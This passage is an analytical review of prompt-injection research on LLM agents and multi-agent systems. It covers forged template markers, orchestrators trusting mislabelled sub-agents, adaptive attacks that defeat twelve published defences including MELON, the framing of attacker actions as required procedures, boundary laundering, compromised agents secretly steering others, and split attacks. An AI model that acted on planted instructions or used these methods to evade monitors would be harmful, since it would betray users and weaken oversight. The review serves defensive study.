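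ChatInject's plain-text baseline, a command to ignore previous instructions, averaged only 5% on AgentDojo. The two studies used different models, but weak wording probably explains some of the gap between their plain-text results. Forged markers might have gained less over better-written plain text.

Deng and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo's office tasks. With delimiters around outside text, Phantom succeeded against GPT-4.1 77% of the time and the plain-text attack 13%. Phantom still succeeded 50% of the time against Qwen-Flash when a filter removed tags. A trained detector stopped attacks much better but badly disrupted ordinary work. Under the plain-text attack, GPT-4o completed 78% of the user's tasks without the detector and 37% with it.

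To find out which part of the structure mattered, the researchers altered successful injections on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and measured the probability that it would begin the attacker's tool call. Breaking the special tokens into ordinary characters barely changed the probability, but removing the brackets around the markers cut it to 0.05%. A defence that only stops outside text from producing special tokens may therefore not be enough. The test covered only attacks that had worked with the structure and failed without it, so it does not show how common such attacks are.

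Deng and colleagues also tried Phantom outside the benchmark, on 942 commercial agents, and found 70 vulnerabilities. This count cannot be compared with a success rate, but it shows that the weakness exists in products as well as in simulations.

### From one agent to a planner and its executors

Almost all of this evidence comes from single agents. In a system with a planner and executors, the agent that reads a web page faces the same attack, and it can do the same damage if it has the necessary tools. If it lacks them, the forged text has to reach an agent that has them, and several other conditions have to hold.

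The markers that disguise the injected text must survive the first agent's report. An agent that summarises a page in its own words will probably drop them, whereas the false error messages used to hijack orchestrators survived because reporting failures is part of an agent's job. The software must also pass the markers on without neutralising them, and they must suit the next agent's backbone model. This is easy when every agent runs on the same model, but a mixture of models might block the attack, as GLM-4.5's insensitivity to other templates suggests.

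However, an attack on an executor may not need a disguise after the first step. In boundary laundering, the planner includes the injected command in its own request to the executor, so the system itself marks the command with real user markers. We cannot use the single-agent success rates to predict how often either route would work.

### The name on a sub-agent

Systems with several agents give an attacker another identity to forge. The descriptions an orchestrator uses to divide up work often name the model each sub-agent runs on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026) tests whether changing these labels changes which sub-agents the orchestrator trusts.

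The benchmark has 1,890 tasks built from 30 risky scenarios, such as installing a malicious add-on. The orchestrator cannot change files itself and must work through four sub-agents. One has a private instruction to ignore the risk, pursue the attacker's goal or seek more control, while the other three serve the user. Depending on the task, the orchestrator sees true identity labels, false ones or none. The labels give a sub-agent's model, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family.

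The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response governed the action rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

The researchers attribute these changes to the labels alone, but the experiment's design does not fully support this. The sub-agents in each task also ran on one of four combinations of models, and in the paper's paired examples the combination changes along with the label, so some of the difference could come from the models. Running every label with every combination would separate the effect of the labels from that of the models.

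A further test, with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator, hid the identities throughout. It was compared with the usual runs, which mixed true, false and hidden labels. A language model scored each run from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. Each of the three rows shows a software package for running teams of agents.

| Software | Missed risks, usual labels | Missed risks, hidden | Final harm, usual labels | Final harm, hidden |
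|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 24.9 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 25.7 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 23.1 | 14.0 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

Hiding the names made the system better at recognising risks, but final harm fell in only one of the three packages. The score for giving a sub-agent authority that the evidence did not support barely changed, falling by at most 0.4 points. When the labels were proven genuine, final harm rose in all three packages. The orchestrator can use a verified name to identify a model, but not to tell whether that model has just read a poisoned page.

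Misplaced trust does not depend on names. Across 16 combinations of orchestrator and software, the orchestrator acted on the risky response an average of 72% of the time even when one sub-agent contradicted it.

In the run described earlier, a sub-agent and its checker both deleted a file because of an instruction in a web page. The sub-agents' identities were hidden, and all four ran on the same model. The orchestrator still accepted both reports and left both agents in charge. Only one of the four had a private instruction to pursue the deletion, so at least one of the two that deleted the file was supposed to be serving the user. The orchestrator had assigned one to do the work and the other to check it, and those roles were enough for it to keep trusting them without a brand name.

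## Attackers that revise their text after each failure

An attacker who sees an attempt fail learns something about what to change. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used this advantage against twelve published defences, most of which originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### The search loop

All of these attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates whatever will produce the next batch. There are four ways of running the loop:

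- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to work out which small changes of wording would make the desired output more likely. One well-known version takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune 20 tokens, or 256,000 queries. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts that model to favour whatever scored well.
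- Search methods keep a pool of earlier attempts and ask a language model to write improved versions of the better ones.
- People type in an attempt, watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and try again. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Attempts are hard to score because AgentDojo's own check records only whether an attack worked, not how close a failed candidate came. The search attack therefore had another model read the agent's response and rate the attempt from 1 to 10. An attacker can also learn to exploit the score. In one reinforcement-learning test, it raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand for this reason.

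### Twelve defences under static and adaptive attack

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output, and RPO adds an automatically tuned protective prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

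Eight of the twelve defenses are relevant to agents. They were tested against the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries per case. Of the other four, RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and StruQ and Data Sentinel were tested without tools.

AgentDojo's static attack had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues report rates above 95% for the search attack against the same defences. Human contestants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The table gives results for two of the four models tested. The last column shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

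| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
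| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting explains little of the 1% attack success rate, which was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. Attacks on that model succeeded only 5% of the time with no added defence. The static attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A static rate near zero may therefore mean only that the model resists AgentDojo's stock wording.

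On three of the four models, the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against both prompt defences, but on GPT-5 Mini it reached only 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. With 80 cases, the drop from 75% to 47% is too large to be chance. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt defences add no robustness, which is true of the other three models but not of GPT-5 Mini, at least within 800 queries. They expect a larger query budget to close the gap, but did not test one.

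PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent then completed about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard preserved the agent's performance on ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of planted text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some texts happened to work only during the user's real task. When the attacker was given details of how MELON worked, it produced text that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

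These attackers could query the real target hundreds of times, and against the detectors they also saw the confidence score. Someone who plants a web page and waits for an agent to read it has neither advantage, although an attacker can often practise on a private copy of the same product. Many attacks also needed far fewer queries, with a median of 13 for successful searches against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

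#### People against the search attack

The 265 and 178 human successes do not show which defence is stronger, because contestants attacked Spotlighting in a Slack task and Prompt Sandwiching in an office task. Success rates per submission also moved in opposite directions when Spotlighting was switched on, rising from 28.8% to 43.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and falling from 10.9% to 2.7% against Grok 4. Each figure covers a single pair of tasks, and contestants put different amounts of effort into different challenges, so these shifts probably reflect who was attacking as much as the effect of the defence.

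On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### Why repeating the task does not help

One winning attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a prerequisite of the user's task. Suppose a user asks for a meeting's guest list. The attacker could write in the calendar entry that the assistant must complete an access procedure before releasing the list, where the procedure is the action the attacker wants.

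Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request at the end because it assumes that planted text distracts the model from what the user wants. This attack instead gives the model a false claim about the procedure needed to fulfill the request. If the model believes the claim, a reminder to fetch the guest list gives it one more reason to carry out the procedure, since the repeated request doesn't specify which steps are required. The false error messages that hijacked orchestrators worked in much the same way, but called for a repair instead of a procedure.

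This framing is also hard to detect. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes about logging or confirmation, and a detector given only the note has no way to check whether the company has such a rule. Flagging every note of this kind will block a lot of real ones.

Knowing whether the step is really necessary would help, but that requires either a trusted source of company procedure or a plan made before the agent read the note. Nasr and colleagues call the framing common but do not count how often it appeared. Their examples show that it can succeed, but they do not compare it with other framings of the same action.

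### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, so the formula overstates the chance of success if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Suppose the 2% is an average over two kinds of task, half with a 4% success rate and half where attacks never succeed. Fifty attempts then break 87% of the first kind and none of the second, or about 44% overall. An adaptive attacker does learn, which raises the chance of success with later attempts. A defender may also notice the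 failures and block the source.

Measured success rates on real models are well below the formula's predictions. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the developer's published test report) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% by the twentieth. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A quoted success rate for this model should therefore include the agent's environment and the number of attempts.

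Studies define "number of attempts" differently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* counts a case as broken if any of N separate searches succeeds, and each search may contain many queries. Other studies count individual revisions within one search. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another adaptive attack, repeats the advice to report every success rate with its attempt budget.

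### AdapTools

Many adaptive attackers revise their approach before the attack. The anchoring study's attacker refined its writing rules on practice tasks and then kept them fixed. *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method against agents that call tools.

To find out why older attacks fail, they first ran those attacks on models that reason in writing before acting, and read the reasoning. The models usually refused because the injected text looked like a security risk or a deliberate distraction, or had nothing to do with the user's task. Reasoning helped the models resist somewhat. One combined attack succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 19.4% of cases with reasoning on and 26.1% with it off.

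AdapTools has one component for the wording and another for the choice of action. For the wording, an attacking model writes a text aimed at a particular tool. If the agent refuses, another model reads the agent's reasoning to diagnose the refusal, then revises the strategy, up to five times. Successful strategies go into a library, and the software merges similar entries. While the library was being built, the attack success rate rose from about 35% with one round to over 80% with more, and levelled off after five.

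The second component picks a harmful action that fits the task. It uses records of ordinary runs to estimate which tool the agent would call next, then chooses the harmful tool closest in meaning. During a purchase, a request to transfer money stands out less than a request to delete a file. This step requires the attacker to see the agent's latest tool call, which someone running a malicious tool server could do. This component raised the success rate from 21.4% to 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and from 52.7% to 60.6% on Qwen3-8B, so most of AdapTools' success does not depend on it.

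The comparison below averages the paper's results over six models. AutoHijacker, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, also uses a language model to improve its text. Its code is not public, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version, which may be weaker than the original.

| Attack | No defence | MELON | Pi-Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHijacker | 26% | 8% | 16% |
| AdapTools | 43% | 22% | 27% |

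The paper concludes that AdapTools is better than AutoHijacker at getting past defences. This is true against MELON, which removed about two thirds of AutoHijacker's successes but only half of AdapTools'. Pi-Detector removed about 40% of each attack's successes, so AdapTools succeeded more often against it only because its success rate was higher without the defence.

These rates are also far below those that Nasr and colleagues obtained against MELON. The gap has no single explanation, because both the models and the attackers differ. AdapTools learned how models refuse and then used its stored strategies, so it adapted to the models but not to the defence around them. The search attack used by Nasr and colleagues kept revising its text against MELON itself.

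### PIMiner

Search attacks usually start from scratch on each new case. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PIMiner, which reuses lessons from earlier cases. One model picks up to three relevant strategies from a library, a second writes an attack and revises it up to ten times, and a third reviews the results and updates the library. The library also includes notes from failures on where a strategy does not work. The second model also sees a summary of what worked on earlier cases against the same target.

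The library came from practice on four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The attacker could see each of the agent's steps during practice, but in the tests it saw only the final output and whether the attack had worked. The researchers used 30 AgentDojo cases and 21 from IPIArena, a benchmark drawn from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

| Target | IPIArena, ten tries | AgentDojo, ten tries |
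|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Of these four, only Sonnet 4.5 was among the practice models. So the strategies transferred to targets that PIMiner had never attacked, but not to Opus 4.5, where each percentage represents a single success. With so few cases, differences of about ten points between the other models mean little.

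PIMiner does seem to depend on its notes. Without the library and the summaries, its average success rate against four models fell by 18 to 20 percentage points. The library also helped an older search attack that keeps a record of its attempts on the current case but not on earlier ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the attacks, adding the library raised that method's success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 14% to 52%.

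PIMiner's results on Sonnet 4.5 show that some cases are much harder to break than others. The first try succeeded in 6 of the 21 IPIArena cases (28.6%). If every try had the same independent chance of success, ten tries would have broken about 97% of the cases. The next nine tries broke only three more, for a total of 9 of 21 (42.9%), even though the attacker was learning from each failure.

Wang, Yin and colleagues compare PIMiner's 28.6% with a first-try rate of 1.0% for human contestants against the same model. This comparison overstates PIMiner's advantage, because the human figure averages over people of all skill levels and PIMiner used strategies it had already developed against that model on other cases from the same benchmark.

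### When a larger collection of attacks trains a weaker defence

Developers also use these tools for defence, by collecting the attacks that succeed and retraining the agent on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. In three of the study's four setups, agents retrained on larger collections of attacks were less safe than those retrained on smaller ones.

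In one setup, two attack tools were trained against Qwen3-4B, a small model, across 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. The most effective of the three hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 19 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 11.

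The comparison is between two trained agents, so it does not mean that training made the model worse than not training it. Chance can occasionally produce a gap of eight tasks out of 40, and the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. The result was repeated across setups, which makes it more convincing than a result from any single setup.

The researchers' explanation is that an attack tool keeps using a trick once it works. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, so an attacker can pass them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes something similar in a competition Lambda ran with UC Berkeley. Attacking agents produced 1,433 winning attacks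 across 21 scenarios, and a substantial group of them used the same few kinds of argument in different business settings. If the researchers' explanation is right, the size of a collection is a poor guide to how varied its attacks are. However, the two collections in the Waterloo study came from different tools, so something other than variety could explain part of the gap.

The study's own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding new techniques. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. According to Zorz, the retrained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (64.95%,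 up from 61.86%), so its added safety did not come from abandoning tasks.

### Newer frontier models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Developers have clearly made progress since the models that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and the gap between Opus 4.5 and the other models in PIMiner's tests also suggests this. But the Gray Swan result only shows that Mythos 5 beats its predecessors on that benchmark, and the twelve defences also had excellent benchmark scores before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

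*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tests whether prompt injection has been solved. Its attacker is a group of agents that share notes as they search for injections that work. The paper concludes that even the most robust and capable models are still vulnerable to the strongest form of prompt injection.

Its test cases ask for harmless actions, so they measure whether a model accepts a planted instruction as genuine separately from whether it refuses harmful requests. Most benchmarks combine the two, so a model that accepts the instruction but refuses because the action is obviously harmful counts as resisting the attack. An attacker could still get this model to do something harmful that looks innocent, such as sending a routine file to the wrong person.

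Success rates by number of attempts do not seem to be public for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The swarm paper suggests that such gaps exist partly because most researchers keep their adaptive attackers private to prevent misuse. When a new model comes out, outsiders can rerun the static attacks but not these adaptive ones.

### Adaptive attacks on a planner and executor

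The adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, AdapTools and PIMiner target agents that read outside text and choose their own next step. None of the three describes a target with a separate planner and executor. PIMiner splits its work among several models, but they are all on the attacker's side. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defences that fix the plan before reading any outside text, because the attack could not have worked in most of their cases. PEAR separates the planner from the executor, but its injected text stayed the same throughout the tests.

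A separate planner would probably slow an attacker's search for text that works. When an attack on a single agent fails, the agent's response often shows why. In a larger system, the reading agent might have left the injected text out of its summary, the planner might have ignored it, or the executor might have refused. Each failure calls for a different revision, and an attacker who sees only the final answer may not be able to tell which one occurred.

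That would raise the number of attempts needed but would not rule out the attack. The loop needs only some text to vary and a score that improves as the text gets closer to working, so it does not depend on how the target is built. Many systems report their progress in detail to help their users, and these reports would supply much of that score.

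## Messages between agents in a six-agent system

Many defences against prompt injection check text only when it enters a system from outside, so they can miss boundary laundering between agents. Paul and Nandy studied this risk in their six-agent system and tested four defences placed between the agents. They report that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defences are sensible, but the researchers did not adapt their attacks to them, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent with each other.

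### Fourteen routes into the system

In this system for analysing financial documents, an orchestrator divides up the work and combines the results. A retrieval agent collects company filings, a code agent runs calculations, an analysis agent works with database records, a compliance agent checks results against regulations, and an output agent delivers the results.

The attacker can write text that the agents read but does not control the agents themselves, and succeeds if one of them acts outside its role, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check. Paul and Nandy describe 14 routes in four groups:

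- **User input (three routes, 19% success):** the text overrides the orchestrator's instructions, imitates system formatting or changes the task midway.
- **Tool outputs (four routes, 43%):** the text arrives in a document, a reply from an online service, an unexpected data field or a tool's description.
- **Messages between agents (four routes, 31%):** a compromised agent puts instructions in its reply, floods the receiver with text, imitates system formatting or requests work outside the planned chain.
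- **The orchestrator's decisions (three routes, 28%):** the attack makes the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, include a corrupted result in the final answer or keep a compromised job running.

The researchers tried 50 texts on each route. Each rate is the highest among three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). Chance could easily explain the gap between 31% and 28%, but probably not the higher rate for tool outputs.

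The attack routes through messages start with an agent that is already compromised, and the paper does not explain how the researchers compromised it. An outsider would have to compromise an agent first, with a 43% chance of doing so through a tool's output. If 31% is the chance that the attack then spreads from that agent, the chance of both would be about 13%.

Paul and Nandy rank attacks through the orchestrator as the most damaging when they succeed, because they let one compromised agent cause the whole system to fail. This is plausible, but the study counted every success equally and did not measure damage.

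The paper also reports that 67% of agents, or four of the six, were vulnerable despite system prompts telling them to reject unauthorised requests. The list of attack routes names only four agents as targets: the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents. Only two routes, both aimed at any agent, could target the compliance and output agents, so these agents may look safer only because fewer attacks targeted them.

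### The four defences

With signed messages, each message carries a digital signature and a provenance record that names the agent that wrote it, the task that agent was doing and the earlier contributors. The receiver checks the signature before processing the message and sets aside anything unsigned.

Cleaning applies three checks whenever text enters or leaves an agent. Software compares the text with the expected structure, a small classifier looks for instructions where there should be only data, and a length limit stops one message from crowding out the receiver's own instructions.

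Limited tool rights give each agent access only to the tools its role requires. The retrieval agent can search documents but cannot run code. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to ignore them.

A separate monitor detects anomalies using a map of which agents normally write to each other and in what order. It flags unexpected recipients, unusual message volumes and steps out of sequence.

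The table gives attack success rates for each group of routes. The last column averages all 14 routes equally.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages | Orchestrator | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Cleaning | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Limited tool rights | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
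| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Cleaning had the largest effect overall because it worked best against attacks through tool outputs, the most successful group. The average with all four defences is 3.2%, not the 4.2% that the paper reports, so the paper slightly understates how well the defences worked.

Two other inconsistencies are more serious. The paper says that signing prevents three of the four message attacks. The fourth, flooding the receiver with text, succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had no effect on flooding, the average across the four attacks would be at least 7%, but the paper reports 2.8%. Cleaning includes a length limit meant to stop flooding, yet it left the success rate of message attacks at exactly 31%. The paper explains neither result, so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

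Paul and Nandy also report that limiting agents' tool rights eliminated privilege escalation, which here means an agent using tools outside its role. Many attacks still succeeded, because a compromised agent can misuse the tools it has or pass on a false result.

#### Adaptation and cost

The researchers adapted the attacks to the system without the four defences, revising failed texts to get past its system prompts, then tested the defences with the texts fixed. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that did well in static tests like this, so these defences are probably weaker than the drop to 4.2% suggests, as Paul and Nandy partly acknowledge. Limited tool rights should resist adaptive attacks best, since rewording a text cannot give an agent access it lacks.

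The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds. The classifier flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, about 30% of ordinary jobs would contain at least one false alarm. The paper does not report how many legitimate tasks the system completed with the defences on, so their effect on utility is unknown.

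### What a signature proves

To sign a message, software combines the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. An outsider cannot forge the signature or change the message without the receiver noticing.

Signing messages does not prevent boundary laundering. If a planted document persuades the retrieval agent to recommend a harmful step, the agent's software signs the recommendation as it would any other message. The signature is valid, so the receiver now has proof that the recommendation came from a trusted agent.

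It is therefore hard to see how signing stopped nearly all the attacks from compromised agents. The researchers may have inserted the attack messages without the sender's key, which would have tested forgery rather than compromise. The provenance record could help if it also listed the outside documents an agent had read and the receiver treated messages listing such documents with more caution, but the paper does not describe such a rule.

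Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that a lying agent can sign a false message with its own key, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the message is true. Ghosh built a test with 712 false messages, such as a claim that a person had approved a refund. A plain version of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712. Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712.

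Ghosh's own protocol requires independent evidence for each claim, taken from a log that the agent cannot write to. It accepted 10 false messages, all of which cited real but outdated evidence, such as a test that passed before the code changed. It also cannot stop a compromised agent from making a harmful request that the agent has permission to make.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well signing works and where it falls short. In the system tested, an orchestrator turned a user's request into a list of requirements, and software signed the list. Other agents then proposed a decision, such as who should get access to a file, and software checked the decision against the list. The table shows how often the final decision broke one of the user's requirements.

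| Model | List altered after writing, unsigned | List altered after writing, signed | No attack, signed | Text injected before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 0% | 11% | 64% |
| gemma-4-12b | 92% | 0% | 17% | 97% |

Signing prevented all harm from alterations in transit, mostly because the system refused to act on an altered list. The system completed no tasks correctly in those runs, so an attacker who can alter messages can still block the work. For the last column, the researchers added one line to the request before the orchestrator read it. Every resulting violation came from a list that was already corrupt when the software signed it.

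Without an attack, the signed lists also lowered gpt-oss-20b's rate of correct decisions to 64% of runs, from 97% with ordinary structured messages. Unsigned lists did no better, so the drop came from turning the request into checkable requirements and not from the signature.

Chen and colleagues then tested a set of checks that run before signing. The checks blocked every violation caused by the injected line, but also refused between 11% and 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. The researchers had based some of the rules on the attack texts, so a reworded attack might get through.

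Signing also protects only the channels that use it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes software that drops unsigned records from an agent's memory before the model reads them. Text with a false claim of authority could still arrive through a tool's output, which the software does not check.

### A compromised agent compared with injected text

A compromised agent can forward a planted sentence, but it can also argue for the attacker's goal and change its approach as other agents reply. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) compares this threat with simple injected text. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, simulates five systems: a travel planner, a personal assistant, a financial newspaper, a software company and a debate. It has 238 carefully edited harmful actions and 699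 more for training attackers and defences.

The researchers secretly instructed one agent to appear to do its normal job while getting another agent to carry out a harmful action. They repeated each test with every eligible agent as the adversary. The share of harmful actions for which at least one adversary succeeded ranged from 40% to 82% across eight models.

For comparison, the researchers put a standard command to ignore earlier instructions in either the user's request or a tool's output. The table covers the six models they tested in all these ways. Its second column averages the results from the five systems, because the paper's own overall averages do not match those results.

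| Model | At least one compromised agent succeeds | Average compromised agent | Text in user's request | Text in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 68% | 31% | 52% | 28% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 42% | 64% | 31% |
| Mistral | 59% | 26% | 58% | 38% |
| Command-R | 49% | 25% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 71% | 33% | 60% | 59% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 22% | 41% | 38% |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that compromised agents are much more effective than injected text. This holds for most models if the attacker can try every agent in turn. On average, though, a compromised agent was less effective than text injected into the user's request on all six models, and less effective than text injected into a tool's output on three.

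The attack's success depended heavily on which agent was compromised. In the software company, a compromised chief executive, which acted as the orchestrator, got the programmer to carry out the harmful action in 83% of cases. No other compromised agent succeeded in more than 28%. The researchers suggest that an orchestrator's requests seem less suspicious because other agents expect it to assign work. This result supports Paul and Nandy's concern about orchestrators, although the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how much damage they did.

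Nöther and colleagues also tested a monitor that read every message between agents and ended the run if it detected an adversary. It reduced attack success by 27% on GPT-4.1 and 63% on Mistral, in relative terms, without reducing the quality of ordinary work. Paul and Nandy's anomaly detector reduced orchestrator attacks by 84%, but it was tested against fixed texts, whereas the monitor was tested against agents that were trying to avoid suspicion.

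### Two parts that meet at one agent

A monitor that judges each message separately may miss an attack split into parts. In Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the attacker places a key phrase in the user's request and a hidden template in the prompt of one remote agent. The system splits the request into segments and sends each to an agent. The attack is meant to work only if the segment with the key phrase reaches the agent with the template.

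The researchers tested four conditions: neither part, the key alone, the template alone, and both. They arranged the agents in a star, a chain or a branching network. On three small open models, the average success rate with both parts was 23% to 33%. It rose to 60–65% after they optimised the routing and the placement of the two parts.

In some of those tests, the template alone triggered the attack in 20% to 50% of runs. The effect of combining the key and the template was clearer with GPT-5-mini, where the key alone triggered the attack in 5% of runs, the template alone in 3%, and the two together in 73%.

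That 73% depends heavily on the simulated routing. Arif and colleagues assume the attacker cannot control the router, but their optimisation adjusts a number that makes segments containing the key more likely to reach the compromised agent. With that number at zero, GPT-5-mini's rate was 22%. A real attacker would have to find wording that influences a real router as much. The attacker also needs access to both the user's request and a remote agent's prompt.

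Restricting agents to approved tools lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5-mini from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the text it needed lowered it to 58%. But the study counted an attack as successful when the compromised agent printed a reserved word, which requires no tool. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether tool limits would prevent real harm.

Signatures would not expose the attack, because the user did send the request and the remote agent did send the reply. Checking each part separately could also fail, which is consistent with a formal proof that individually secure agents can form an insecure system. A defence would need to track which pieces of text reach the same agent and check them together with that agent's own prompt, which an outside supplier may keep secret.

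## Reported attacks on deployed products

Most of the attacks described so far ran on benchmarks or on systems researchers built for the purpose. There is less evidence about products that companies sell or use. Security researchers have used Amazon's commercial agent service and a copy of Google's own automation to show that an attacker can use one agent to reach another. Criminals have begun to plant instructions in web pages and sell tools for doing so. But security companies have described only a few, simple criminal cases, and none involves an orchestrator and its sub-agents.

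### Amazon Bedrock

Companies use Amazon Bedrock Agents to build and run agents on Amazon's cloud. Amazon calls the orchestrator a supervisor and its sub-agents collaborators. In the basic mode, the supervisor divides up every request, passes the parts to collaborators and combines what they return. In a second mode, a router sends each simple request straight to the most suitable collaborator, which replies to the user without involving the supervisor. Only complex or unclear requests reach the supervisor, so a rule that exists only in the supervisor's prompt does not cover the simple ones.

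*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on both modes. The target was a sample application that Amazon publishes for training, in which a supervisor and three collaborators advise on energy use. The researchers ran it in their own accounts on Amazon's Nova Premier model, kept the standard prompts and did not turn on Bedrock's protections against prompt injection.

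The attacker was an ordinary user of the chatbot, which makes this direct injection. The victim would have been the company running the chatbot. In AgentDojo the user is the victim, so a defence can treat the user's request as trusted, but that assumption would have failed here.

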